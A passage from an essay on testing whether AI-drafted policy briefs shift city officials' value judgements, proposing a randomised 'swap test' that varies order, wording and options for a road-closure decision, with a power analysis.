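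The city also brings together a panel of residents chosen by lot. The organisers ask them what matters to them and what could be done before showing them the shortlist. The panel suggests closing the road but giving permits to disabled people and carers. Engineers, not the drafting system, estimate the effects. The new option is best at every value in the official's range for access, so she no longer needs an exact one. She recommends it, and the city publishes her weights, the rejected options and the reasons.

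A new option won't always remove the conflict. If permits had proved unworkable, she would have had to choose a value for access and defend it in public. The panel also takes months, which a city can justify for its main shopping road but not for every pedestrian crossing.

### How a swap test could detect a shift in weights

None of these steps shows whether the tool's briefs tend to change what officials care about. The city could find out by adapting what Helming and Marsh call a *swap test*, which means changing a detail in a prompt and comparing the chatbot's answers. Researchers would instead change the brief and compare officials' judgements.

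Officials first answer some practice questions about safety, cost and access. Researchers group them by experience, department and those answers, then randomly assign members of each group to different briefs about the shopping road. Every figure stays the same, but the briefs vary in three ways:

- **order**: safety or access comes first;
- **wording**: closure "prevents 30 of 40 serious injuries" or "leaves 10 of 40";
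- **option set**: the permit scheme is present or absent.

Using all eight combinations lets researchers separate the three effects. The officials choose an option, then write down what they believe each option would do. Next, everyone sees the same complete table, with both wordings, and chooses again. Two weeks later, they make similar choices about a different road, without AI.

| Result | What it suggests |
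|---|---|
| First choices differ, but agree once everyone sees the full table | A shift in outcome |
| The groups believe different things about the options' effects | A change in estimates |
| The groups have the same beliefs but still choose differently with the full table | A possible shift in weights |
| The difference also appears on the new road, where beliefs again match | A shift in weights that has lasted |

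The new road matters because people may stick to their first choice simply to appear consistent. That motive can't explain a difference in how they trade safety against access on a road they haven't judged before.

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference in officials' valuations would matter. In the original choice between closure and cameras, the decision changes when access is valued at £8,000 per resident. If officials who read about safety first typically valued access at £6,000, and those who read about access first valued it at £9,000, the order of the two paragraphs would determine whether the road was closed. Valuations of £5,000 and £5,500 would lead to the same decision, though a difference of that size could matter if it recurred across many other decisions.

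Small differences are hard to detect. Suppose 60% of 100 officials who read about safety first choose closure for the new road, compared with 45% of 100 who read about access first. The gap is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29. Reliably detecting a gap of 5 points would take roughly 1,600 officials in each group, far more than one city's transport department employs. Cities could pool their staff, ask each official several questions and use the practice answers to reduce noise. Finding no significant difference would be reassuring only if the confidence interval also excluded any gap large enough to matter.

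An agency could submit the results as part of the evidence that Green asks for. Interpreting them would not require agreement on which decision is correct, because the test measures only whether judgements depend on something that nobody would defend as a reason. But briefs written by people may sway officials just as much, so the researchers should test some of those with the same swaps.

The city would also need to run the tool on many similar roads and count how often it lists safety first. If the order varies at random, its effects will partly cancel out across decisions, but if the tool lists safety first nine times out of ten, the order will mostly push the city's decisions the same way.
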